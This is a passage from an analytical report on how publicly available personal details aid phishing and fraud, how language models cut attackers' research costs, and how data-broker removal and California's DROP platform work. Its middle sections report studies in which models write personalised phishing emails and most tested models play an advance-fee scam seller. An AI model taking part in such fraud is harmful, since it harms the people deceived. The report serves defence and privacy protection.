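The cleanest evidence comes from a 2005 phishing test at Indiana University, described in *Social Phishing* (2007). Researchers identified students' friends from social networking sites and sent one group of students an email that appeared to come from a friend. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university address. Both emails linked to a site outside the university that asked for the student's university password. In the first group, 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% of the control group.

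Only the sender differed, so the gap between the two rates measures the value of knowing who someone's friends are. Both rates are probably higher than an attacker would get today, because the researchers chose students who disclosed a lot about themselves, and because faking a friend's address was easy in 2005, whereas many organisations now have controls that make it harder. But an attacker who can't fake the address can still use the friend's name or take over the friend's account. In a third test, a coding error produced emails that seemed to come from the recipients themselves, and 53% still entered their passwords.

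*Spear phishing in organisations explained* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers sent a phishing email to 593 employees and randomly gave half of them a personalised opening line. Such a line can hold little more than a name, which is one of the easiest facts to find. Of the employees who got it, 29% handed over personal information, about 1.5 times the 19% among those who got a general opening.

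Braun and colleagues studied emails tailored to the organisation rather than the person. These "spear phishing" emails used information about the employer from websites, or seemed to come from its IT or personnel department. Staff clicked on 10% of them and 7% of the generic emails. The companies had paid for the tests and chosen the emails, so the two kinds were not assigned at random, and only half of the organisations received the tailored kind. Some of the difference in clicks could therefore come from differences between the organisations.

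Some deceptive messages succeed without a true detail. In *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent more than 1,200 students a message from a made-up person with a link to party pictures. The link was clicked by 20% of those who received it by email and 42.5% of those who received it by Facebook message. The most common reason students gave for clicking was curiosity (34%).

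### From a click to a loss

Most of these experiments don't measure what happens after the click. A click by itself usually does the victim no harm, because the attacker still needs a password, a payment or an infected computer. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payoff, so they borrowed rates from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry.

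Personalisation may also matter after the click. In the campaigns studied by Braun and colleagues that led to a fake login page, a third of the people who clicked on a generic email went on to submit data, compared with half of those who clicked on a tailored one. Across all delivered emails, tailoring raised clicks by a factor of about 2.3 and submissions by a factor of about 3.4. If real attacks follow the same pattern, click rates understate how much personal details help an attacker, and so how much removing them could prevent. The gap between the two kinds of organisation complicates these figures as well.

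Saying you would open a link is even further from suffering a loss than clicking on it is. People in the survey by Francia and colleagues said they would open the link in 31.9% of the least detailed emails, while staff at TU Braunschweig clicked on about 4% of the generic emails they received. The emails and the people were different, but such a wide gap is a reason to use the survey only to compare one kind of detail with another. Francia and colleagues also warn against reading its percentages as click rates.

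None of these experiments tested phone calls, and none tried to get anyone to make a payment or change a supplier's bank details, the kind of deception behind the $3.05 billion that the FBI attributes to business email compromise. There is therefore the least evidence about payment fraud, which is the most expensive case for the clerk's office because it pays suppliers.

### What each of the clerk's seven facts adds

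The experiments allow a rough ranking of the facts a stranger can learn about the clerk. The evidence is much stronger for the top half than for the bottom half, and the order of the two indirect entries, the supplier and the spouse, is a matter of judgement.

| Rank | Fact | What it adds to a deception | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deputy's name | Password rate of 72% instead of 16% when a friend seemed to be the sender (*Social Phishing*). Stated clicks of 43.0% instead of 31.9% with a coworker, a project and job details (Francia and colleagues) | Direct for a known contact, though one test is old and the other is a survey |
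| 2 | Name and post | Personal information from 29% instead of 19% with a personalised opening (*Spear phishing in organisations explained*). No clear effect on stated clicks (Francia and colleagues) | Direct for the opening line, weak for the job title |
| 3 | Supplier of the records system | Clicks of 10% instead of 7% with details of the organisation (Braun and colleagues) | Indirect: no test of a supplier's name |
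| 4 | Spouse's name | Possibly a lot, if a spouse works like a friend | None for relatives |
| Unranked | Office email | Delivers the message, and gives a search something to start from (Czybik and colleagues) | None for credibility |
| Unranked | Mobile number | Opens another channel, and the channel can matter (Benenson and colleagues) | None for texts or calls |
| Unranked | Home address | Unknown | None |

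The detail with the best evidence is the deputy's name, which is useful because it links two colleagues. The county publishes it on its own page, and a removal service can do nothing about that page. Data brokers mainly sell mobile numbers, home addresses and relatives' names, and none of these experiments measured whether such details make a message more convincing. They might, for example in a fake courier's text that gives the right street or a call about a spouse's accident. For now, the reason to delete the clerk's address is to keep people from turning up at her home.

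## What cheap research changes in the attacker's arithmetic

Personal details make a deceptive message more effective, but for a long time few people received messages that contained them. For most targets, finding the details cost more than it brought in. Deleting information therefore used to protect people in two ways, by making research more expensive and by making the message less convincing. Cheap research has greatly weakened the first protection.

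### Why attackers spared most people

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research set out the older theory in several papers. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Generic phishing is scalable because sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million. Targeted attacks need work on each person, so their cost rises in proportion to the number of people. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* puts spear phishing that uses information about the target in this second group.

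One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. An attacker who spent an hour at the minimum wage on each target could reach only 386 people for that sum. In the Indiana University test, a friend's name made the email 4.5 times as successful. Herley calculated that an improvement of that size would have been profitable for the spammer only if it cost less than $0.00002 per message.

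Targeted attackers therefore needed victims who had far more to lose than average and whom they could identify from a distance. Fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, so it made sense to ignore nearly everyone. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses the example of a dog's name, which might occasionally give access to a bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

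In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe this limit as a choice between breadth and depth, and expect language models to let attackers have both.

### The break-even chance

For an attacker who wants money, a target is worth attacking when

*q* × *V* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the target loses money, *V* is the average amount taken when that happens, and *c* is the cost per target, including research. The attacker breaks even when *q* = *c*/*V*.

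Suppose the average take is $500. Half an hour of manual research at $20 an hour costs $10, so the attacker must succeed with more than 2% of targets to profit. Czybik and colleagues estimate that 4,010 personalised emails cost about $120 to produce. They spent $20 on web searches and estimated the other $100 by assuming that a graphics processor rented for $2 an hour ran for 50 hours. At 3 cents per email, the break-even success rate is 0.006%. (Their introduction instead gives $150 for 3,310 people, which would raise the rate to 0.009%.) If removing information made each target ten times as expensive, the break-even rate would still be only 0.06%.

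Nobody knows the value of *q*, but a rough estimate is enough for comparison. In the TU Braunschweig test, 10.4% of people clicked on the personalised emails that models wrote. If 2.35% of clicks led to a loss, the median rate at which clicks lead to sales in online marketing, *q* would be about 0.24% and the average target would bring in $1.22. The attacker would lose almost $9 per target by researching for half an hour, but would earn $1.19 with automated research, or 92 cents if that research cost ten times as much. The cost of automated research would have to rise about fortyfold before the attack stopped being profitable.

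Attackers can also be selective. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) models an attacker who scores everyone on whatever is visible, such as job or neighbourhood, and attacks those above a threshold. In one of Herley's examples, the score has a 90% chance of ranking a person who would lose money above one who would not. Combining that example with the figures above gives the most profitable strategy at each cost.

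| Cost per target | Break-even chance | Share attacked of those who would lose money | Share attacked of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (half an hour by hand) | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| $0.30 (automated, ten times dearer) | 0.06% | 95% | 45% |
| $0.03 (automated) | 0.006% | 99.8% | 87% |

Automated research exposes most of the people who were previously protected because researching them manually cost too much. If automated research were ten times as expensive, attackers would stop targeting about half of the people who would not have lost anything, but only about 5% of those who would have.

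Lowering *q* still reduces losses, whatever research costs. Perfect removal of public information would have prevented about 44% of the clicks on personalised emails at TU Braunschweig, which would cut losses per 1,000 targets from about $1,220 to about $690.

The amount an attacker can steal matters as much as the cost of research. At the FBI's average of about $123,000 per business email compromise complaint, half an hour of manual research covers its cost if it succeeds once in 12,300 attempts. The clerk's office, which pays suppliers, was therefore always worth researching by hand, but the clerk's own bank account probably was not. Cheap research makes the most difference to people with ordinary sums to lose.

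Models may also increase what attackers gain. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool. The models also found evidence of an executive's affair. Criminals who broke into someone's computer could use the same method to work out what that person would pay most to keep private.

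### Where criminals still need people

Three cents covers only the research and the email. Heiding and colleagues made a fuller estimate in 2024, with a much smaller average take of $136. For each email, they counted 4 cents for the model, 1 cent for new sending addresses, since spam filters start to block an address after heavy use, and one minute of a person's time. That minute costs 58 cents at the average US wage, more than ten times the other two costs combined.

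Even one minute of human labour per email can make the attack unprofitable. At the median marketing conversion rate, Heiding and colleagues' automated attacker earned $66 an hour more than an average US job would pay. At the lowest rate, 0.6% of clicks, the attacker earned $11 an hour less than the job, but would have made money without the minute of labour. Human experts, who spent half an hour on each email, earned less than the job at every rate, although their work was slightly profitable at the highest rate when compared with a Russian wage.

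Heiding and colleagues also estimate that building the automated system would cost $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. At Russian wages, the attacker would recover this after about 10,200 targets at the median rate and 54,100 at the lowest. Like other scalable attacks, this one is expensive to set up and cheap to repeat. Targeting one county's staff would not justify the expense, but an attacker can use the same tool on every county.

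#### Conversations

Many frauds also require someone to answer the victim's questions, and models can increasingly do this. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, asked ten models to play a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Eight of them did so in almost every conversation. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in payment, and running both sides cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment. The test shows that most of the models will play the seller at low cost, but it doesn't measure how often people would pay, because the buyers were also models. It also left out creating marketplace accounts and handling real money.

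Longer frauds have been slower to automate. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminals force trafficked workers to build fake relationships online and steer victims into fraudulent investments. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did the scripted chatting. All 34 people interviewed since late 2024 said they used ChatGPT every day, but insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for models. Senior staff handle the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, because a mistake can waste weeks of preparation.

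The researchers then ran a week-long trial in which 22 volunteers chatted with a person and a model, believing both to be human. At the end, 46% installed an app the model recommended and 18% installed one the person recommended. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced criminals might have done better. Even so, conversation quality is unlikely to remain the obstacle for long.

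#### Cashing out and avoiding detection

Turning access into money is harder to automate. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves use money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. According to Herley, a mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank notices, so recruiting mules is the limiting factor in bank password theft. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) lists registering merchant accounts, obtaining bank cards and recruiting mules as costs that criminals pay in full for each additional account.

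Some frauds avoid part of this problem by persuading victims to make the payment themselves, though the criminal still needs an account to receive the money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) points out that banks find such payments hard to spot because the login, device and timing all look normal.

Sending many emails also attracts attention. Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial filter flagged only one of their 3,949 test emails, but they note that the repeated sender names would have exposed the campaign once someone noticed the pattern. An attacker can vary the names and addresses, though this takes extra work.

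Evidence from criminals' forums is consistent with this. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and found little disruption of cybercrime as a whole. The changes they found were mainly in running bots, writing first-contact emails and social fraud. They describe administration, cashing out and managing customers as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, and cheap research into targets removes none of that work.

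### Who takes the clerk's place

When something other than cost limits an attacker, not everyone who passes the break-even test becomes a target. Suppose a group has a list of 5,000 county officials but can send only 1,000 messages a month without being noticed. Every official is worth spending 3 cents on, so the group writes to the 1,000 with the highest expected take.

The clerk ranks 900th. She deletes what she can, so the group expects to make less from her and she drops to 2,000th. The official who was 1,001st now gets a message. The clerk's expected loss to this group falls from about $1.22 a month to zero, while the other official's rises from zero to nearly as much. Deleting her data helped her, but total losses have hardly changed.

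If all 5,000 officials remove their data, the result depends on what limits the group:

- **Messages.** The group still sends 1,000 a month, but fewer succeed. If removal cuts *q* from 0.24% to 0.14%, monthly losses fall from about $1,220 to about $690.
- **Accounts for receiving money.** Suppose the group has enough accounts for five thefts a month, worth $2,500. It used to need about 2,000 messages to fill them and now needs about 3,600. The extra messages cost less than $50, so the group sends them and total losses stay the same.
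- **Nothing.** The group already writes to everyone, so nobody takes anyone else's place. Each person who removes data reduces both their own expected loss and the total.

When criminal labour is scarce, someone who removes their data partly shifts the risk to a neighbour. This displacement should matter less as criminals automate more of their work, because with full automation the neighbour would be targeted anyway.

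Widespread removal of public information could also make it harder for attackers to rank targets. In Herley's 2012 model, when each attack costs a significant amount, an attacker who is worse at telling good targets from bad ones attacks fewer people and finds fewer victims. But attackers can also rank people by talking to them. Workers in the scam compounds had to find out a new contact's age, job, city, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. If models hold those conversations, the attacker can get the missing facts cheaply from the targets themselves.

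These are predictions from simple models, and none of this research measured whether attacks move from people who remove their data to people who don't. The models also apply only to attackers who want money. If a man with a grievance against the clerk can't find her house, he will not go to another official's instead, so hiding her address does not shift the danger to a colleague.

### When higher costs would protect people again

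The conclusion that raising costs no longer excludes targets depends on three numbers, and plausible changes to any of them would reverse it.

The most important cost is human time. If removing information forced a person to spend two minutes on each target, say to work out which of three women with the clerk's name is the right one, that would cost about $1.20 at the average US wage. With a $500 take, the break-even chance of success would be 0.24%, the same as the rough estimate of *q*. At a Russian wage the cost would be nearer 25 cents, and the attack would still be profitable. Removal is therefore more likely to exclude a target from attack if it makes the software fail altogether than if it makes the software search for longer.

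The attacker's profit also depends on how often a click leads to a loss. If the true rate is 0.6%, the lowest marketing figure, then *q* is only about 0.06% and the average target brings in about 31 cents. A tenfold rise in research costs, to 30 cents, would then remove nearly all the profit.

The average take could also be much lower than $500. If it were $10, spending even 3 cents per target would be too much, because the attacker would need to succeed with 0.3% of targets to break even. Herley's spammer is in this position, and would still find personal details far too expensive today.

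Higher prices or stricter rules from AI companies would probably not restore the old protection. Czybik and colleagues ran freely available models on a single graphics processor, and criminals can do the same.

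## Deleting records held by data brokers

Data brokers sell three of the seven facts about the clerk: her mobile number, home address and spouse's name. She can ask a broker to delete its record of her, but other brokers and public registers may hold the same details, and the broker may collect them again.

### Where the records come from

People-search sites combine public records, commercial data and social media posts into one page about each person. These pages often mix old and wrong details with current ones, according to *Data Defense*, a test of removal services by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Part of a page may be free, and the rest requires a modest fee or a subscription.

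Brokers also buy from each other. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists other brokers among the industry's sources, along with public records, web pages and details people supplied themselves. Suppose the clerk buys a house and the county records the deed. One broker copies the county's deeds in bulk. A second broker buys that file and joins it to a marketing list that includes her mobile number. A people-search site buys the joined record and publishes it under her name. Four organisations now hold her address, and deleting the page affects only one of them.

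These links between brokers sometimes help the person who opts out. EasyOptOuts, a removal service, sends requests to 134 brokers and expects 42 others to drop the record too, because they get their data from the first group.

Many brokers sell records that nobody can look up by name. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that track phones' locations and people's browsing, mostly for marketing. General Motors sold its customers' driving data to two brokers, which turned it into risk scores for car insurers. Such records can do harm, but a fraudster who wants the clerk's mobile number would go to a people-search site. When He and colleagues sorted brokers by industry, the category that includes people-search sites and directories made up less than 10% of brokers, yet removal services found more of their customers' records there than in any other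 category. The number of brokers that have deleted someone's data is therefore a poor measure of how hard that person has become to find.

### What an opt-out involves

To opt out by hand, a person has to find the listing, follow the site's procedure, usually a form or an email, and check later that the listing is gone. When Consumer Reports ran its test, no federal law gave Americans a right to opt out of people-search sites, and several state privacy laws exempted public information. Some sites required a driving licence number or a current phone number to opt out. Others accepted requests only from an old email account that the person no longer used, and some had pages that seemed designed to trick people into buying a subscription.

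California has stronger rules than most states, but many of its brokers still make requests difficult. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the request procedures of 250 of the 522 brokers on the state's 2025 register and weighted the results to represent all 522. They found that 88% accepted deletion requests. But 43% made people submit several forms, often with the same information, and 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where state rules forbid it. About 20% asked for details such as a device ID or a Social Security number, and 10% had broken links or contact details. One opt-out required eight consecutive CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block automated programs).

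Regulators and journalists have removed some of these obstacles. In August 2026, the California Governor's Office (2026) announced action against an Iowa company that allegedly asked Californians for the last four digits of their Social Security number before they could opt out. The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) describes website code that made it harder for people to use their right to remove personal data. Much of that code has disappeared since the news site exposed it.

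### Why records come back

An opt-out deletes the broker's copy of a record but not the source. The next time the broker imports property records or buys another company's file, it will receive the clerk's details again and publish them unless it can recognise her. It therefore has to keep a little information about her in a suppression list.

Suppression lists can also miss people. If the clerk moves house, changes her surname or gets a new phone number, her new record may not match her entry on the list. According to Consumer Reports, listings sometimes reappear weeks or months after removal, and variations of a profile may exist on other pages of the same site. A study of people's attempts to remove themselves from these sites has the phrase "it feels like whack-a-mole" in its title.

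### What removal services do

A removal service asks the customer for identifying details, searches the brokers it covers for her records, sends opt-out requests and repeats the process every month or every few months. Prices run from $19.99 to more than $1,000 a year.

He and colleagues compared ten services' lists of brokers, which ranged from 115 to 759 entries. Only ten brokers appeared on every list, and two lists typically shared about a fifth of their combined brokers. A long list does not guarantee that a service will find many records. Kanary claimed to cover 317 brokers but found an average of only 14.6 records per customer.

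The more useful measure is the removal rate, the percentage of identified records that are gone after a stated time. Two studies have measured it in different ways.

#### Looking at the sites themselves

Consumer Reports tested seven data-removal services between May and September 2023 with 32 volunteers, half in New York and half in California. It assigned four volunteers to each service, and staff opted out the remaining four by hand. Consumer Reports searched 13 widely used people-search sites at the start and again after a week, a month and four months. The 28 volunteers assigned to a service had 332 profiles at the start, and 117 of these (35%) were gone after four months.

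| Method | Price per year | Gone after a week | Gone after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optery | $249 | 52% | 68% |
| EasyOptOuts | $19.99 | 59% | 65% |
| IDX | $139.92 | 38% | 40% |
| Kanary | $179.88 | 16% | 34% |
| DeleteMe | $129 | 13% | 27% |
| ReputationDefender | $99 | 2% | 6% |
| Confidently | $120 | 0% | 4% |
| Opting out by hand | Free | 70% | 70% |

Price was a poor guide to quality, since the cheapest service did nearly as well as the most expensive. With four people per service, the difference between 65% and 68% is not meaningful, but the gap between the top two services and the bottom two is far too large to be chance. Opting out by hand did as well as the best service and worked faster, but it took more effort, and 14 of the 47 profiles remained.

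The test could have underestimated the services, because Consumer Reports gave them only a name, a current address and a date of birth, and didn't answer their follow-up questions. A diligent customer might do better. The test could also have overestimated the services, because once a profile was gone, Consumer Reports didn't check whether it came back or look for the same person on other pages of the site.

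California's privacy law already required brokers to respond to opt-out requests, and New York had no such law. After four months, 36% of the Californians' profiles were gone, compared with 43% of the New Yorkers'. The samples are too small to show that New Yorkers did better, but there is no sign that a legal right to opt out was helping Californians in 2023.

#### Relying on the services' own reports

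He and colleagues paid for 71 people to use one of four services (Optery, Kanary, Mozilla Monitor and Incogni) for 30 days, and collected the status each service showed for each record. On average, the services listed 48.2% of a customer's records as removed. Incogni had the highest rate, 76.6%, and Kanary the lowest, 23.4%. Kanary's figure is close to the 26% that Consumer Reports found for the same service after a month.

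A dashboard status is weaker evidence of removal than a check of the broker's site. The researchers counted "not found" as removed, because services label these outcomes differently and Optery doesn't separate them. Optery listed almost the same number of records for every customer, including brokers that may never have held anything about them. It also recorded all its removals within the first 32 hours, perhaps partly because there was nothing to remove. One of the researchers subscribed to all four services and confirmed that the removals were real, but nobody checked the other customers' results.

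Many of the records were about other people. The researchers asked participants to review the records found in their name, and 25 did. They recognised 41.1% as about themselves, judged 30.7% to be about other people and were unsure about the rest. Incogni's customers couldn't take part, because the service doesn't show them the details in each record. At these rates, between 21 and 35 of the records on a dashboard with 50 removals would really be about the customer.

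Deleting records may even make the clerk easier to find. If her removal service deletes the records of people who share her name but misses hers, an attacker no longer has to work out which record belongs to the county official.

More than three quarters of the participants were students, who probably have shorter job histories, fewer properties and fewer court records than most customers. The services might find more records for a county clerk in her fifties, and a larger share of those records might actually be about her, but that can't be determined from this study.

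### Twelve copies of one address

In the Consumer Reports test, the 28 customers had an average of 11.9 profiles each. Someone who wants the clerk's address may need only one profile, so the chance that none is left matters most. If a person has *n* profiles and each disappears with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that all disappear is *r*<sup>*n*</sup>, and the expected number left is *n*(1 − *r*).

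| Removal rate | Profiles left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (average service) | 7.7 | 4 in a million |
| 70% (by hand) | 3.6 | 1.5% |
| 94% | 0.7 | 48% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 89% |

A method that removes 70% of profiles removes every profile for only one or two people in a hundred. The clerk would need a method that removes about 94% to have an even chance of disappearing from these sites, and no method in either study came close to that.

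Cheap research takes away most of the benefit of removing only some copies of a fact. Suppose the clerk opts out by hand, and a stranger then tries two of the sites that used to list her. He has a 49% chance of finding nothing, and he may give up. An agent that checks all of the sites for a few cents has only a 1.5% chance of finding nothing.

The evidence contradicts the assumption of independence in several ways. Removal rates differ greatly between sites. Over four months, 66% of profiles disappeared from PeopleFinders but only 16% from CheckPeople. If the clerk has a profile on CheckPeople and a 16% chance of removing it, her chance of removing all her profiles cannot exceed 16%, however high the removal rates are at the other sites.

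Other dependencies raise the chance of removing every profile. When one broker supplies another, a single deletion can clear both. Some people are also easier to remove than others, perhaps because they have an unusual name or because a service has better details for them. He et al. found that a service could remove one customer's record from a broker but fail to remove another's from the same broker. If successes cluster among certain people, more than 1.5% of people will lose every profile, while others will keep more profiles than average.

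In the Consumer Reports test, all 32 volunteers still had information on at least one site after four months. Complete removal is therefore probably uncommon, though only four of the volunteers had manual opt-outs.

### One request to every registered broker

In 2023 California passed the Delete Act, which ordered the state to create a single place for deletion requests. The result is the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to residents in January 2026. Brokers had to start acting on the requests from 1 August. DROP works in seven steps:

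1. The resident proves that she lives in California through a system run by another state agency. DROP keeps only the result of that check.
2. She enters her name, email address, phone number and other basic details. She can add identifiers for her phone, television or car, which some brokers use to track people.
3. DROP hashes each detail, which means running it through a formula that turns it into a scrambled code. The same input always gives the same code.
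4. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the lists of codes. It takes only the lists for the kinds of detail it already holds, so a broker with email addresses and no phone numbers skips the phone list.
5. The broker tidies and hashes its own records in the same way and looks for identical codes.
6. If it finds a match, it deletes everything it holds about that person, apart from exempt information. It then reports a status for the request.
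7. It keeps the request, compares it with any new data it collects and deletes her details again if they return.

Steps 1 to 3 follow the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state privacy agency that runs the platform. The account of what brokers do comes mainly from CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), and the detail about skipping lists comes from its *DROP Update* (2026).

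The last step deals with records that reappear after deletion. According to CalPrivacy's *How DROP works*, even a broker that finds no match must keep the request. If the broker later collects a matching record, it must report the new status the next time it uses the platform. Logging in alone doesn't satisfy the 45-day rule, because the definition of access in CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* requires brokers to retrieve a list.

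#### What exact matching catches and misses

Two codes match only if the original details were identical. Brokers therefore convert names to a standard form before hashing them. CalPrivacy gives the example of "Björn O'Connor-López", which becomes "bjornoconnorlopez". Standardising removes differences in accents and punctuation, but it doesn't link a person's current details to a maiden name, a nickname or an old email address. A record under the clerk's previous surname would therefore not match.

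This strictness makes a broker less likely to delete the wrong woman's record, a common problem for the removal services that He and colleagues studied. But it also means the clerk has to remember every identifier that a broker might hold. Adding old names, phone numbers and email addresses to her request should catch more records.

Hashing does not fully hide her details. A US phone number has only ten digits, so a broker could in principle hash every possible number and work out the numbers on the phone list. But brokers already hold many of those numbers, and the rules limit what they may do with the information.

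#### What each status means

| Status | What the broker found | What the broker can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Record deleted | A match | Exempt details, and copies in backups that it isn't using |
| Record opted out of sale | Several people who fit the same identifier | The whole record, but it can't sell or share it |
| Record exempted | A match, with nothing it has to delete | The whole record |
| Record not found | No match | Anything filed under details she didn't enter |
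| Pending | It has not processed the request yet | Everything, for now |

A broker that downloads the lists the day before the clerk signs up may not see her request for another 45 days, and can then take up to 45 more to process it, so the status of her request can take about 90 days to appear.

The exemption for public records matters most to the clerk. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), brokers do not have to delete information that the government makes public. Cloudwards' *California Launches DROP, a Free Data Broker Information Deletion Platform for Residents* gives property, vehicle and voting records as examples. PPC Land's *California approves regulations for data broker deletion platform* explains that "Record exempted" applies only when the whole record is exempt. If a broker has the clerk's address from a deed and her mobile number from a marketing list, it can delete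 the number, keep the address and correctly report "Record deleted".

As a defence against social engineering, "Record opted out of sale" could be a better result than deletion, though it may sound worse. A stranger can buy only what a broker sells, so unless someone steals it, he can't get a record that the broker keeps but can't sell.

### What the deletion figures measure

*California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that more than 600,000 Californians were using DROP by 24 November 2026. The director of California's privacy agency said that each had forced more than 200 deletions on average, which makes at least 120 million deletions in under four months. In early October, the agency counted about 550,000 users. At least one broker had deleted data for 99% of them, and 100 or more brokers had done so for 70%.

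No removal service approaches this scale, and the request is free. But the figures don't show what share of a person's records gets deleted. More than 660 brokers receive each request, and many never held anything about the person, so 200 deletions could be nearly all of the person's records or half of them. A deletion also counts the same whether the broker held a full profile or one advertising ID.

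Tobin (2026), writing in *The Fine Print*, a column on the blog of a company that sells a privacy app, points out that brokers report their own deletions, so a count based on those reports measures what brokers say they did. He suggests publishing the totals for each status brokers report and having auditors check a sample of "Record deleted" reports against the data the broker still holds.

Brokers' figures may be unreliable. Before DROP began processing requests, the Delete Act made brokers publish how many privacy requests they received and how they dealt with them. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked all 522 brokers on the 2025 register after the July 2025 deadline and found that 9% had published everything the law required, while 45% had published no request figures at all. The researchers later compared the 2024 figures on brokers' websites with those the same brokers gave the state.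 Only 27 of 457 brokers had reported identical numbers in both places.

Those results concern paperwork, and brokers faced no fines for failing to publish their request figures. But the penalty for failing to delete data is $200 per person per day, according to the CalPrivacy presentation *From Legislation to Reality*. A broker that ignored requests from 1,000 people for 30 days would owe $6 million. That gives a company with a lot to lose a strong reason to comply, if the agency can detect the failure.

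So far, outsiders have few ways to check whether brokers delete records. Under CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, independent audits of brokers begin in January 2028 and recur every three years. The Markup, a news site, is running a quicker test. Its *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked residents to request their data from some of the largest brokers before the August deadline and again afterwards, to see whether the data had changed, grown or disappeared. The Markup does not appear to have published any results yet. The volunteers will probably be more interested in privacy than most Californians, but this should matter little because the test compares the same people's data before and after the deadline.

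#### Companies outside the register

DROP reaches only the brokers that register. He and colleagues cite estimates that about 5,000 data brokers are in operation. They also found that 71.7% of the brokers on ten removal services' lists were not on any state's register in 2024. Some of these brokers may not have needed to register, but others may have failed to. California's register has grown since then, from 459 brokers in spring 2025 to more than 575 by February 2026, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*. California is one of only four states with such a register, according to CalPrivacy's *About DROP and the Delete Act*, and only its residents can use DROP.

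Many ordinary businesses also hold copies, because they buy brokers' data to fill gaps in their customer records. Until now, Californians could make a business delete only the data it had collected from them. A law signed on 27 September 2026 will extend this right to data from third parties, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets businesses keep a suppression list so that the data doesn't return. People will still have to ask each business separately. The change should protect them mainly against data theft, because strangers can't search a business's customer database, but a criminal who breaks into it can copy everything.

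### What a removal service learns about its customers

A removal service has to collect the clerk's personal data before it can request deletion. All ten services that He and colleagues compared require a name, an email address and at least a city. DeleteMe also requires a street address, a date of birth and a phone number, and EasyOptOuts requires the names of relatives. Some services accept an identity document but don't require one. The resulting file is accurate and up to date, and it would be more useful to a criminal than most of the listings it helps to remove.

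Consumer Reports found that, as of July 2024, the policies of DeleteMe, IDX, Optery and ReputationDefender allowed customers' information to pass to another company in a merger or sale. Optery gave customers at least 30 days to delete their accounts first. IDX was also using an unencrypted connection to confirm email addresses, so someone on the same network could have intercepted them. EasyOptOuts hid most of a customer's details even when the customer was logged in, in case someone else got into the account.

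Parts of the data-removal industry also have a conflict of interest. He et al. note that journalists had exposed links between the head of one removal service, Onerep, and several people-search sites. Consumer Reports found an advertisement for Onerep on ClustrMaps, a people-search site, just after removing a volunteer's data from it.

Giving a service less information is a reasonable precaution, but it may leave more records in place. Consumer Reports gave its services little information and thought that adding old addresses might have improved the results. But in the study by He and colleagues, Mozilla Monitor asked for the least information of the three services that participants could check, and it had the highest share of records that belonged to the customer (57%). The clerk could start with the required details and add others only if the service misses listings she can see. If she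 lives in California, she can avoid most of the problem by using DROP, which doesn't store her details in readable form.

### What the clerk loses from view

| Fact | Copies that deletion can remove | Copies that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile number | Brokers' records and people-search listings | Stolen databases, and brokers that ignore or never receive the request |
| Home address | The same | Property and voting records, and brokers' copies of them |
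| Spouse's name | The same | The deed, the clerk's own posts, the spouse's listings |
| Name and post, office email, deputy's name, supplier | None that matter | The county's website and contract notices |

Deletion is most likely to hide a person's mobile number. The number doesn't normally appear on a deed, so a broker that deletes it has no public register to copy it from again.

Her address is harder to hide, and she runs the office that publishes it. Deletion still helps, because a stranger anywhere can look up her name on a people-search site, while a county register may require him to know which county to search or to visit an office. Deletion helps a county official less than most people, since her job title reveals the county. Some officials have stronger legal rights against brokers and registers, which a later section covers.

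Her spouse's listings are easy to overlook. They show the same address and name her as a relative, and her own opt-out doesn't remove them. An attacker who finds nothing under her name can search for her spouse instead. If both have 12 profiles and each of the 24 has a 70% chance of being removed, the chance that all 24 are removed is about 0.02%. The couple would do better to opt out together, though this can cost more. At Kanary, for example, adding a family member costs another $90 a year.

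How soon she starts also matters. Consumer Reports found that nearly 80% of the profiles that disappeared within four months were gone in the first week, including all those removed by manual opt-outs. DROP can take three months. If the clerk makes an unpopular decision on Monday and threats appear online on Tuesday, a new DROP request will probably be too slow to help. She would have to opt out of the main people-search sites by hand, and three or four listings would probably remain.

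## Publishing less about oneself

The clerk can also publish less about herself. She can close accounts, give out an address that isn't her home, and ask search engines and chatbot companies to stop showing her details. These measures protect facts she has not yet published much better than facts other people have already copied.
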